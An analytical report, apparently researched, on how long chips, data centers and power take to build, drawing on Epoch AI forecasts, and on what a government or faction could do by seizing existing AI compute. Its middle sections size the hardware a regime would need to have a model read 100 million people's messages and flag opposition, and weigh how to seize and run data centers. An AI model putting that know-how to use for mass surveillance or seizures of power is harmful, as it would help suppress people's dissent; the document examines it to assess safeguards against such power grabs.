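A new AI data center needs chips, a site and power, and builders can work on all three at once. The slowest of the three is therefore on the critical path, which gives a simple rule for the total wait:

total = max(chips, site, power) + installation

"Max" means the longest of the three waits, which all start on the day of the decision. The chips term is the time until finished chips, with their memory and packaging, are ready to ship. The site term is the time until there is a building with working cooling and electrical equipment, and the power term is the time until enough electricity can reach it. Installation comes last because technicians need the chips, building and power before they can test the racks at full load.

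Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chips take 12 months, the site 14, the power 30 and the installation 3. The first three waits overlap and installation follows the longest, so the total is 33 months. Cutting the wait for power to 14 months would save 16 months, but cutting it further would save nothing because the site also takes 14.

Electrical equipment makes up less than 10 percent of a data center's cost, according to Antena 3's *SUA riscă să piardă cursa pentru dominația AI cu China*, but one late transformer can hold up the whole project.

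The rule is slightly too pessimistic for a large campus, which opens one building at a time. Installation has also become faster for some companies. In May 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it, but by the end of that year it took only weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

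### Epoch AI's table of lead times

In its 2025 forecast of a slowdown, Epoch AI estimated how the lead time grows with the amount an AI company invests in computing power:

| What the company has to do | Its investment in computing power | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
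| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The $300 billion in the last row is the investment at which a company would need so many chips that upgrading existing fabs might not be enough. The two years for an upgrade consist of 12 to 18 months for the tools to arrive plus time to install them and raise the yield.

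From the first row to the last, investment grows about ten-thousandfold, or four tenfold steps, and the lead time grows by four to five years. Epoch AI rounds this to one year per tenfold increase. But the steps are uneven, and going from a fab upgrade to a new fab adds two to three years in a single step. For a company that can still grow without new fabs, the one-year average overstates the next delay.

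Longer lead times slow growth because investors have to wait longer before they see what each step earns. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, represents this friction as an extra cost of expanding quickly, so a planner with enough money can still expand quickly. In that model, the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI right away. Epoch AI calls this result dubious and notes that GATE doesn't explicitly include delays from steps that must happen in sequence.

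### When a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive

Epoch AI illustrates its rule with OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025. Its spending on computing had grown 2.2-fold in a year. If that continued, the number of years until it had $1 trillion worth would be

ln(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(2.2) = 5.3

Counting from mid-2025, that is late 2030. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 factors of ten. Adding one year per factor of ten gives mid-2032, but Epoch AI's chart shows about 2035.

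The difference arises because Epoch AI lets the delays accumulate. It doesn't give the formula, but one simple version comes close to its date. Three 2.2-fold increases make about a tenfold increase, which adds a year to the lead time, so each one adds about a third of a year. If the first increase takes one year, the second 1.3, the third 1.7 and so on, then OpenAI reaches $1 trillion after 9.3 years, in late 2034.

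The forecast depends heavily on this choice and on the size of the delay. Epoch AI's best guess is a year per tenfold increase, but in discussing its uncertainty it says the figure might be "4 months instead of 8 months". If delays accumulate, 8 months would put the trillion-dollar cluster in mid-2033 and 4 months in early 2032. So the same argument supports a delay of anywhere from one to five years.

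Epoch AI gives several reasons why the delay could be shorter. Investors might learn to predict what a larger system will earn, for example from better benchmarks, instead of waiting for each result. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding. A government could pay for everything up front in an "AI Manhattan Project". Epoch AI still expects a slowdown, though it admits there is little evidence on how much time extra money can save.

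### What has happened since the forecast

OpenAI's growth has sped up since the forecast. It spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, compared with $35 billion at the earlier rate of growth. The power capacity of its data centers rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and its computing power grew about fourfold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put the growth in spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic.

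Growth has been slower worldwide. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and might only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic could increase their computing power faster than the world's total grew because they started with a small share of it, 15 to 20 percent together at the end of 2025. This can't continue for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with 20 percent and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world's total triples, would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the factories' output. The forecast can't be properly tested until then, so the growth since 2025 doesn't refute it.

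Epoch AI's other work is more optimistic about the next few years. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, expects the world's AI computing power to keep growing 2.3-fold a year until 2030, and finds that companies had already committed to the clusters due by 2028. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that money is unlikely to be the next limit, which weakens the part of the slowdown argument that depends on cautious investors.

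xAI's two sites near Memphis give the physical part some support. Colossus 1 took four months to reach 139 megawatts of computing equipment, while Colossus 2 took 15 to 16 months to reach about seven times as much. That is almost a year longer for slightly less than a tenfold increase, as Epoch AI's rule would suggest. But two projects are too few to establish a rule, and the first had the advantage of an empty factory.

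### A leading American company adding 1 GW

The cases below apply the rule to three actors. Times are in months from a decision in December 2026, and the 1 GW or 10 GW includes cooling. The ranges come from the projects and order books in earlier sections where possible, and otherwise from stated assumptions. They show what the rule implies and aren't confidence intervals.

The company in this case buys chips regularly and has plenty of money, but it hasn't ordered anything for the new site.

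| | Process time | Queue time | Legal time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 4 | 2–14 | 0 | 6–18 |
| Site | 11–18 | 0 | 1–4 | 12–22 |
| Power | 6–12 | 6–18 | Up to 12, during the queue | 12–30 |
| Installation | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole project | | | | 15–33 |

In 2025, OpenAI added 1.3 GW and about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, so 1 GW holds roughly a million. That is about 4 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The four months of process time are the 16 weeks from processor to finished chip. The length of the queue is an assumption. At the low end, the company redirects chips from an existing order, and at the high end, its suppliers make it wait more than a year.

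The range for the site is based on Colossus 2 and Amazon's New Carlisle campus, minus three months for installation. The low end for power requires rented turbines like those xAI found for Colossus 2. The high end is for the mix of engines and resold turbines, which takes about two and a half years.

Power takes longest at the high end of the range and as long as the site at the low end. If the company could skip every queue, the range would shrink only to 15–25 months, because the site would then take longest. Its best strategy is to order generators and transformers before starting on the building.

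Transformers could make the wait much longer. Antena 3, citing the research firm Sightline Climate through Bloomberg, reports waits of up to five years for large ones, compared with 24 to 30 months before 2020. Wood Mackenzie gave an average of about one year for 2021. If Sightline is right, more of today's wait is process time than Wood Mackenzie's figures suggest, so a favored buyer could save less time by jumping the queue.

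Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front. Its lead-time table lists two to three years for an investment of about that size, near the upper half of this range.

### A government that commandeers 10 GW

Now suppose the US government takes first place in every queue and waives federal and state reviews. Suppose also that Taiwan keeps delivering chips, which the US can't order it to do.

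| | Process time | Queue time | Legal time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5–10 | 0 | 0 | 5–10 |
| Site | 12–24 | 0 | 0 | 12–24 |
| Power | 12–25 | 0 | 0 | 12–25 |
| Installation | 3–6 | 0 | 0 | 3–6 |
| Whole project | | | | 15–31 |

Using ten gigawatts would take about 10 million H100-equivalents. At the 2026 rate, Nvidia makes that many in about five months, so the government could get them in about five months by taking all of its output, or in about ten by taking half.

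The high estimate for power assumes 13 GW of generators, the same ratio as in the earlier example, where 1.3 GW of mixed sources supplied 1 GW. At GE Vernova's recent rate of 12 GW a year, factories need 13 months to make them, and crews need another year to install the last ones. The low estimate assumes the government connects the sites to the existing grid and forces other customers to cut their use. It then waits mainly for transformers and substations.

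The government's total wait is almost the same as the company's, but for ten times the capacity. Priority and legal authority help the government mostly by letting it build on a larger scale. They do little to shorten the fastest possible build, because the low end of the company's range already assumes that it avoids most of the queues and legal delays.

The weakest assumption here is that there would be enough skilled workers. In April 2026, only 5 GW of the 12 to 16 GW of American data centers planned for that year was under construction, according to TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed*. The government would need to have twice that much under construction at once. It could move crews from other projects, but if the whole country had too few electricians, the last sites would take longer than 24 months.

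At $38 billion per gigawatt, the 10 GW project would cost about $380 billion. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* considers a national project spending $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy that NASA received at the peak of the Apollo program. At that rate, the government could pay for the 10 GW in about 19 months. Epoch AI estimated that three years of such spending could produce a training run about two years ahead of the trend.

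Private companies have already passed that level of spending. The largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A government could still get ahead of them by using all its chips for one project, since the companies divide theirs among many competing projects.

Some governments would insist on new buildings. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that a secret national project needs a new data center, because builders can't add strong security against foreign spies to an existing one. A faction more worried about its own citizens than about foreign spies might take over existing sites instead.

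### A newcomer without access to advanced chips

The third actor is a state with money and authority over its own territory, but without foreign AI chips or an experienced chipmaker. It wants to make leading-edge chips itself and use them in a 1 GW data center.

| | Process time | Queue time | Legal time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 60–84 | During process time | Foreign export controls, with no end date | At least 60–84 |
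| Site | 11–18 | 0 | 1–4 | 12–22 |
| Power | 12–24 | 0–24 | Waived | 12–48 |
| Installation | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole project | | | | At least 63–87 |

The chips estimate uses the five to seven years that TSMC's chairman gave for a new process. That is probably too short for a newcomer, and a state that can't buy EUV machines might never succeed.

The chips would arrive so much later than everything else that the newcomer could wait a year before ordering generators, and more than three years before clearing land, without causing a delay. Paying for faster construction would not finish the project any sooner.

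Export controls add legal time that the newcomer can't waive, because other governments impose them. Those governments can lift them overnight. If they did, and suppliers agreed to sell, the newcomer would be in roughly the same position as the American company, with a wait of one to three years.

An actor that already has older fabs doesn't have to wait as long. China's 2026 output of Ascend chips with Chinese memory is about 500,000 H100-equivalents, so two years of production at that rate would match the million in the American company's new data center. Huawei's Horinger site gets about half as much computing power from each gigawatt of computing equipment as OpenAI gets from a gigawatt of capacity. China would therefore need about twice the electricity for the same computing power, which it can supply more easily than most countries.

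### Whether chips or power limited AI in 2026

Executives and analysts disagreed about this throughout the year. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the race to rebuild AI data centers before the grid hits* (2026) quoted Elon Musk as saying that the industry would soon be "producing more chips than we can turn on". In October, The Week's *Data centers* (2026) summarized a Bloomberg column with the same warning, and cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned data center capacity might open in the near term. Axios reported in April that the industry couldn't buy enough computing power to meet demand, even with record spending.

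If the whole industry were short of power, the number of idle chips should keep growing. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were running. Recent deliveries could account for much of the gap, because the stock triples every year. A delay of only three months between sale and operation would leave about a quarter of the chips not yet running, even with unlimited power.

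Buyers were also still competing for scarce wafers and memory. Companies that couldn't turn on the chips they had would have less reason to pay high prices for more, though some might have ordered early for sites that open later.

Chips therefore probably limited the world's total AI computing power in 2026, while electricity limited many individual American sites. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* (2026), the economist Sampsa Samila says that reliable power at the right place and time is scarce, rather than energy overall. This fits both observations, because one company can have chips in storage while it waits for a late substation, and another can have a powered building but no chips.

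Which wait is longest also depends on who is building. An established American company with chips on order is most likely to wait for power. A government that commandeers chips gets those first, then waits for sites and generators. For a newcomer, and for China, chips take the longest by far. According to the Bloomberg column, almost half of the planned American capacity belongs to first-time developers, who are less likely to have secured chips or power in advance.

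The bottleneck in the United States could shift from chips toward power after 2027. TSMC's new fabs should begin adding to the chip supply in 2027 and 2028, while new buyers of large gas turbines are getting delivery dates after 2030. A long shortage of memory chips might prevent the shift.

More efficient data centers could also free up some power. Nvidia says about 30 percent of the electricity entering data centers doesn't reach AI work, mostly because of cooling and losses along the way. If builders halved that share, the same power connection could run about 20 percent more chips.

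### What jumping the queue does to everyone else

Suppose a factory finishes one turbine a month, and a buyer is thirtieth in line. If a government moves that buyer to the front, the buyer gets its turbine 29 months sooner, and the 29 buyers who were ahead of it each wait one month longer. Either way, the factory delivers 30 turbines in 30 months.

This is why one actor can build within the waits in the government's table, even though everyone could not do so at once. High prices may persuade manufacturers to expand, so a buyer who pays for a better place in line can eventually raise total output. A seizure might discourage manufacturers from expanding, if they come to expect the government to take their next machines too.

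Who gets priority for new capacity can greatly change the balance between actors, even if the total stays the same. Suppose a government has 10 GW of AI capacity, its rivals together have another 10 GW, and the world's factories can supply 10 GW more in a year. If the two sides share the new capacity equally, each ends up with 15 GW. If the government takes all of it, the government has 20 GW and its rivals still have 10. That is only a third more than the government would have had from sharing, but it gives the government twice its rivals' capacity instead of the same amount.

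The largest buyers' share of AI computing power is already growing without any government order. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Much of this capacity serves their cloud customers, so these percentages don't measure how much the companies use themselves.

Having more computing power than rivals matters most in contests with other states and companies that also use AI, for example over cyberattacks or weapons. It matters less for controlling a population, because most citizens, judges and civil servants don't need a data center to resist. To control them, a regime needs enough computing power for the job, and it gains little from having more than its rivals.

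If an American government took equipment that foreign customers had ordered, those customers' governments could also retaliate by holding back transformers and chips that the United States imports. The American waits for power and chips would then grow again.

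## What can be done with computing power that already exists

The main objection to the buffer claim is that an actor who already controls enough chips doesn't have to wait for fabs, turbines or data centers. How far this weakens the claim depends on how much computing power exists and how much a particular kind of control would require.

### The stock and who controls it

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It checks its count for Nvidia against the company's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025.

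Total AI chip sales had grown to about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that computing power grew 2.6-fold over the following year, which implies about 31 million by mid-2026. At that pace, the total would pass 50 million around the end of 2026, though the newest chips take months to install.

Capacity for running AI agents grew even faster, 4.6-fold. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps. It has to keep a long record of earlier steps in memory, so it benefits from the better memory of new chips. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73 percent of this capacity in mid-2026, but only half of the peak computing power. In a test with one large model, Blackwell chips reached about half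 the output that Epoch AI's formula predicts. Even so, someone who seizes a data center full of older chips can run fewer agents than its computing power in H100-equivalents suggests.

The companies that develop the leading models use less than half of the world's running chips, or at most about half. The table shows the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range |
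|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| xAI | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

Together they used about 6 million of the 12 to 16 million that were running. Epoch AI thinks the rest went to smaller AI companies, open models, image and video generation, scientific models, and the systems that choose ads and posts on social media.

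OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. They rent it from cloud companies, OpenAI mostly on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, and Meta owned about 2.3 million. A government that took over OpenAI's offices would therefore get its models but hardly any chips. If it took over a cloud company instead, it would get millions of chips, but not necessarily the right to run the models of that company's customers.

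Many more chips are on order. *Nvidia Says AI Chip Orders Could Hit At Least $1 Trillion* (Small, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, doubled his earlier projection and now expects at least $1 trillion in orders through 2027. The computers in a one-gigawatt data center cost about $19 billion and provide roughly a million H100-equivalents, so $1 trillion would buy around 50 million. Huang was speaking at his own company's conference, and customers can cancel orders, but even half that many would more than double the stock of late 2025.

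### How many workers OpenAI's chips could replace

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. The calculation counts tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is about three-quarters of an English word.

1. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44 percent of them, or 480,000, to run finished models.
2. Chips rarely work at full speed. Epoch AI assumed that these achieved 5 to 30 percent of their peak, which gives about 10^25 operations a day.
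3. A large model uses only some of its parameters for each token, called its active parameters. Each one takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token took 100 to 600 billion operations.
4. Dividing the second number by the third gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

Usage data give a similar figure. ChatGPT sent around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for business customers brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI settled on an estimate of 19 trillion.

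It is much harder to say how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's chips equal to 80 million people. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens. A workday would then take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the chips would equal 2.4 to 24 million people.

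Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Another method, which compares the chips' calculation speed with rough estimates for the human brain, gives only about 100,000. Epoch AI knew the number of chips to within about 30 percent, so most of the disagreement is about what counts as a day's work.

### How many agents the chips shipped through 2027 could run

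*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to estimate how many AI agents could run at once, because that supply limits how many AI chips the industry can make. It calculates how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips could be made with the HBM projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiplies by the number of agents that one chip can run at once.

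Companies can measure that last number directly. Artificial Analysis, for example, replays recorded coding sessions on a system and counts how many agents the system can serve before service falls below a set standard.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 to 171 million agents running at the same time with the best current models. An agent can run all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times a 40-hour job, so these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model.

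Most of this hardware doesn't exist yet. If memory shipments double each year, only three-sevenths of the three-year total will have shipped by the end of 2026, enough for 14 to 73 million agents. The estimate leaves out delays in building data centers. It also assumes every chip runs agents, although developers need chips for research and training too, which used about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025.

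AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, assumes faster agents. It predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. In hours of thought, that equals 50 million people. The speed could matter more than the number, because a government that plans in a day what takes its opponents seven weeks can act before they have prepared.

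### Whether the agents can do the work

All of these estimates measure how much work the hardware could do if the models were good enough. Epoch AI notes that people can do many tasks that AI systems can't, no matter how much computing power they use. Li and Bye also count only hours and say that the quality of agents' work varies.

In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans that Epoch AI published in August 2026, one in five said AI now does work they used to give to a coworker or contractor. But handing over a few tasks is very different from replacing the coworker, and workers may not know how good the AI's work is.

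Token counts can also exaggerate how much agents do. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that by August 2026 agents were using about five times as many tokens as people on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models (seven-day averages of 7.3 trillion for agents and 1.4 trillion for people). More than 85 percent of the agents' tokens came from text that the system had already processed and stored, and rereading such text raises the token count without a matching increase in work done.

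Large numbers of agents are also hard to coordinate. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in a July 2026 report that even millions of automated researchers may be limited by how well they can divide a problem and recombine their results. This would limit surveillance and routine administration less, because one agent can read one person's messages without waiting for another agent to read the neighbor's.

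### Reading the messages of 100 million people

Suppose a regime wants a language model to read everything 100 million people write and receive, and to flag signs of opposition. Assume 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words) per person per day and a fairly small model with 10 billion active parameters.

Each token takes 2 × 10^10 operations, so 5 × 10^11 tokens a day take 10^22 operations. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 30 percent of that, it does 2.6 × 10^19 a day, so the regime needs about 400 H100s. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* lists an H100 at $25,000, so 400 would cost $10 million.

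The table shows how the number grows with more text, a larger model and a larger population.

| People | Active parameters | Tokens per person per day | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10 billion | 5,000 | 400 |
| 100 million | 10 billion | 50,000 | 4,000 |
| 100 million | 100 billion | 50,000 | 39,000 |
| 1.4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 540,000 |

Fifty thousand tokens is about as much as people say in four hours of conversation, so the second row could include phone calls as well as messages. The work in the third row would require fewer chips than xAI installed at Colossus 1 in four months. The work in the last row, for a country the size of China, would require slightly more computing power than China's 2026 output of Ascend chips with Chinese memory could provide.

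These figures depend on how efficiently the chips run. At 5 percent of peak speed instead of 30 percent, the regime would need six times as many chips. But 30 percent is probably realistic for reading, which depends mostly on calculation speed. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the calculation that best matched 111 real test runs put chips at 65 percent of peak speed in work limited by calculation.

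The figure of 400 can be checked against another estimate in the same study. It estimates that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, could read 160 billion tokens and write 20 billion every second. The regime has to read only about 6 million tokens a second, which would take around 120 of those chips, equal to about 300 H100s. At the same time, the model could write several hundred words about each person every day.

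The computing is therefore a small part of the problem. The regime first has to get the messages. It could order phone companies and email providers to hand them over, but many apps encrypt messages so that even the provider can't read them. The regime would have to ban those apps or hack people's phones. It also needs software to turn recorded calls into text, which the table leaves out.

Errors are a bigger obstacle. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 of the 100 million people are organizing resistance, and the model correctly flags 90 percent of them but also 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 9,000 organizers and about a million innocent people. If an officer can check ten people a day, 10,000 officers need about ten days to check one day's list.

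The regime could have a better model recheck the list first. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need another 10^22 operations to read 50,000 tokens about each of the million people, which would take the same 400 H100s a day. This would remove many careless errors, but it would help much less with ambiguous messages or with people who know that a machine is reading and choose their words accordingly.

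An actor also needs loyal police to make arrests from the list. One who already controls a loyal force can use the list immediately, and may not care much about false accusations if the aim is to frighten people.

### Jobs that need more chips, or more than chips

The 2025 estimate for OpenAI works out to about 15 workers per H100-equivalent, with a range of 0.8 to 625. This gives a rough idea of how much computing power larger jobs would need if the models could do them.

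| Job | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of chips sold by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The desk work of 2 million officials | 140,000 | 3,200–2.4 million | 0.4% |
| The work of 100 million knowledge workers | 7 million | 160,000–120 million | About 22% |

The first job would fit into one large existing data center, unless the true number is near the top of the range. This matters because officials who refuse to carry out illegal orders are one of the main protections against a seizure of power. But officials also inspect buildings, interview people and command others, so a regime with agents that can do only the paperwork would still depend on human staff.

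The second job would need more than a fifth of all the AI chips ever sold, and at the pessimistic end of the range it would need more chips than exist. It would still cover only the knowledge workers of one country. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that 7 million digital workers would be too few for explosive economic growth even if AI could fully replace people, since the world's working population was about a hundred times larger. An actor who wants to automate most of an economy therefore needs new fabs and power plants.

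AI running on existing chips can design a robot and write its software, but factories still have to make the motors, batteries and frames and assemble them. The same is true of drones and missiles. AI on existing chips can also help loyal soldiers choose targets, plan operations and monitor their officers, but it can't replace a million soldiers. Slow construction therefore protects most against an actor who can't persuade enough people to enforce his orders, because he would have to build machines to do it.

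### What two years of better software would do

The same chips can do more work each year because models become more efficient. In a September 2026 report, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI measured the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, which is 13-fold a year or 160-fold over two years.

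*The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finds that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and programming fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. It attributes the fall to cheaper hardware, better algorithms and economic forces. Only part of this fall helps the owner of a fixed stock of chips, because neither cheaper new hardware nor lower profit margins make existing chips faster.

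Hardware's share seems fairly small. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 does about 37 times as much per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, a gain of about 1.5-fold a year. Dividing 13 by 1.5 leaves almost 9-fold a year for software and economic forces together, or about 75-fold in two years. At the low end, the Institute for Progress estimates a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, or 9-fold in two years, although its figure is for training models rather than running them.

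| Job | H100s today | After a 9-fold gain | After a 75-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the messages of 100 million people | 400 | 44 | 5 |
| The desk work of 2 million officials | 140,000 | 16,000 | 1,900 |

Even the smaller gain is larger than what most construction projects could deliver in the same time. Two years from now, an actor with 100,000 H100s could do what would take 900,000 today, without adding any chips or power.

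These gains apply only to things models can already do, so if no current model is reliable enough to run a ministry, they won't make one reliable enough. Companies also sometimes train cheap models to do well on the kinds of questions used in benchmarks, so the cost of real work may have fallen more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score.

Researchers also have to develop the better models. A regime that seized the chips but lost the researchers would have to rely on open models, which anyone can download. It could get part of the gain immediately, since the chips in Li and Bye's estimate can run 11 to 58 times as many agents with the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro as with the leading models, though some of those agents would make more mistakes.

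### Taking over chips that others use

Five American companies own most of the computing power, so a US government would need to give orders to only a few chief executives to reach millions of chips. This weakens one defense of the buffer, which is that nobody controls the whole stock because the chips belong to many companies and sit in many countries. Smaller jobs don't require a seizure. A faction inside Google that diverted 400 H100s' worth of computing power would be using less than 0.01% of what the company owned at the end of 2025, and many others could rent that much.

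Most of the chips are also busy. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply them grows 3.4-fold, and prices for renting chips rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Anyone who takes a large share of the chips has to switch off something else. Customers would quickly notice if chatbots, coding tools or cloud services stopped working, and the companies would lose revenue that pays for the next data centers.

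Some uses of computing power are easier to interrupt than others. Outside analysts estimated that about half of Meta's AI computing power went to recommending posts and ads in mid-2025. Interrupting that use would make people's feeds less interesting, but hospitals and banks could keep running. Half of what Meta owned at the end of 2025 would be over a million H100-equivalents. At the central estimates, that is enough for every job in the tables so far except replacing 100 million knowledge workers.

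More chips may also sit idle later. Li and Bye calculate that if just a fifth of the computing power in their estimate served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices are falling fast, so Li and Bye's figure is probably too high. But if demand does fall short, an actor could take over unused chips with much less disruption than taking chips already in use.

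A regime that seized a data center would find it harder to run the chips than to take the building. Technicians have to replace failed parts and keep the cooling working, and engineers have to run the software that assigns work to thousands of chips. If they refused, locked the accounts or deleted the models, the regime could lose weeks or months. It would have less trouble if the company's management cooperated and the staff came to work as usual.

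Anthropic's takeover of Colossus 1 is an example of a cooperative takeover. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on computing in all of 2025, for the site's roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of Colossus 2. The contract transferred the use of a very large data center from one AI company to a rival, with no new construction. It is weak evidence about a hostile seizure, because xAI wanted the money and so had good reason to help.

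### How long a seized stock would last

Chips fail, and a regime that foreign suppliers have cut off can't replace them. But sales have grown so quickly that most of the existing computing power is new. If the total grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, about 62 percent of it was less than a year old at that point.

Suppose a tenth of the regime's remaining chips fail each year, which is an invented rate, and it can't replace any. After two years it still has 81 percent of them. If better software triples the work each chip can do every year, the remaining chips can then do more than seven times as much work as the full set did at the start. Without better software, the regime would lose half its capacity in six to seven years.

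## Whether AI could shorten construction

AI could speed up construction by planning the work better, directing the crews, or eventually controlling robots that replace them. Nobody has seen robots build a fab or a power plant, so most of the evidence consists of calculations about an economy that doesn't exist yet. In several of these calculations, fully automated factories could double in number about once a year. Each new fab could still take two years to build in an economy that doubles every year, so these results don't by themselves refute the buffer claim.

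### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues describe three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI develops better training methods and other software, which make it better at developing software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine materials and build and run fabs, which increases the number of chips.

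| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration, this loop alone | Chance of acceleration, with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into fabs, then many months to make the chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | 80% | 90% |

A fab can start making a new chip design within weeks. But Davidson and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue growth that making as many chips as already exist takes about a year.

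"Acceleration" here means that each step of progress takes less time than the one before. This happens if doubling research effort more than doubles the result. Suppose AI does all the research, so that better AI means more effort, and each doubling of effort produces *r* doublings of efficiency. In the simplest model, each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

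For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last, while at 0.4 each takes almost three times as long as the last and progress soon stalls. For chip production, the argument is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design pushes *r* above 1.

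These probabilities are very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They don't indicate how soon anything would happen. The production loop is the most likely to accelerate but has the longest delay. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, its initial pace is no faster than that of AI progress in 2020–2024.

Who gains power also depends on which loops drive AI progress. If software alone is enough, power would be concentrated among the owners of chips and algorithms, possibly a single company. If progress also needs chip research, Davidson and colleagues expect countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands to gain influence. If it needs new factories too, influence would also go to mining, construction and energy companies in many countries, including China and the Gulf states.

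This spreads power between countries, but not necessarily within them. Needing mines, builders and power companies doesn't place an extra check on a government that already controls them all. Davidson and colleagues think authoritarian countries might even expand industry faster, because they can regulate less and invest more of what they produce. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such a country could lose the race to advanced AI but still achieve industrial dominance.

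### From AI-directed crews to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar examine physical production more closely in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. At first, people would still do the physical work, wearing cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them and advise each one in real time.

Forethought estimates that AI could increase physical output about tenfold. Better advice would make workers twice as productive, and better management would make firms three times as productive. Office workers moving into manual jobs would double the manual workforce.

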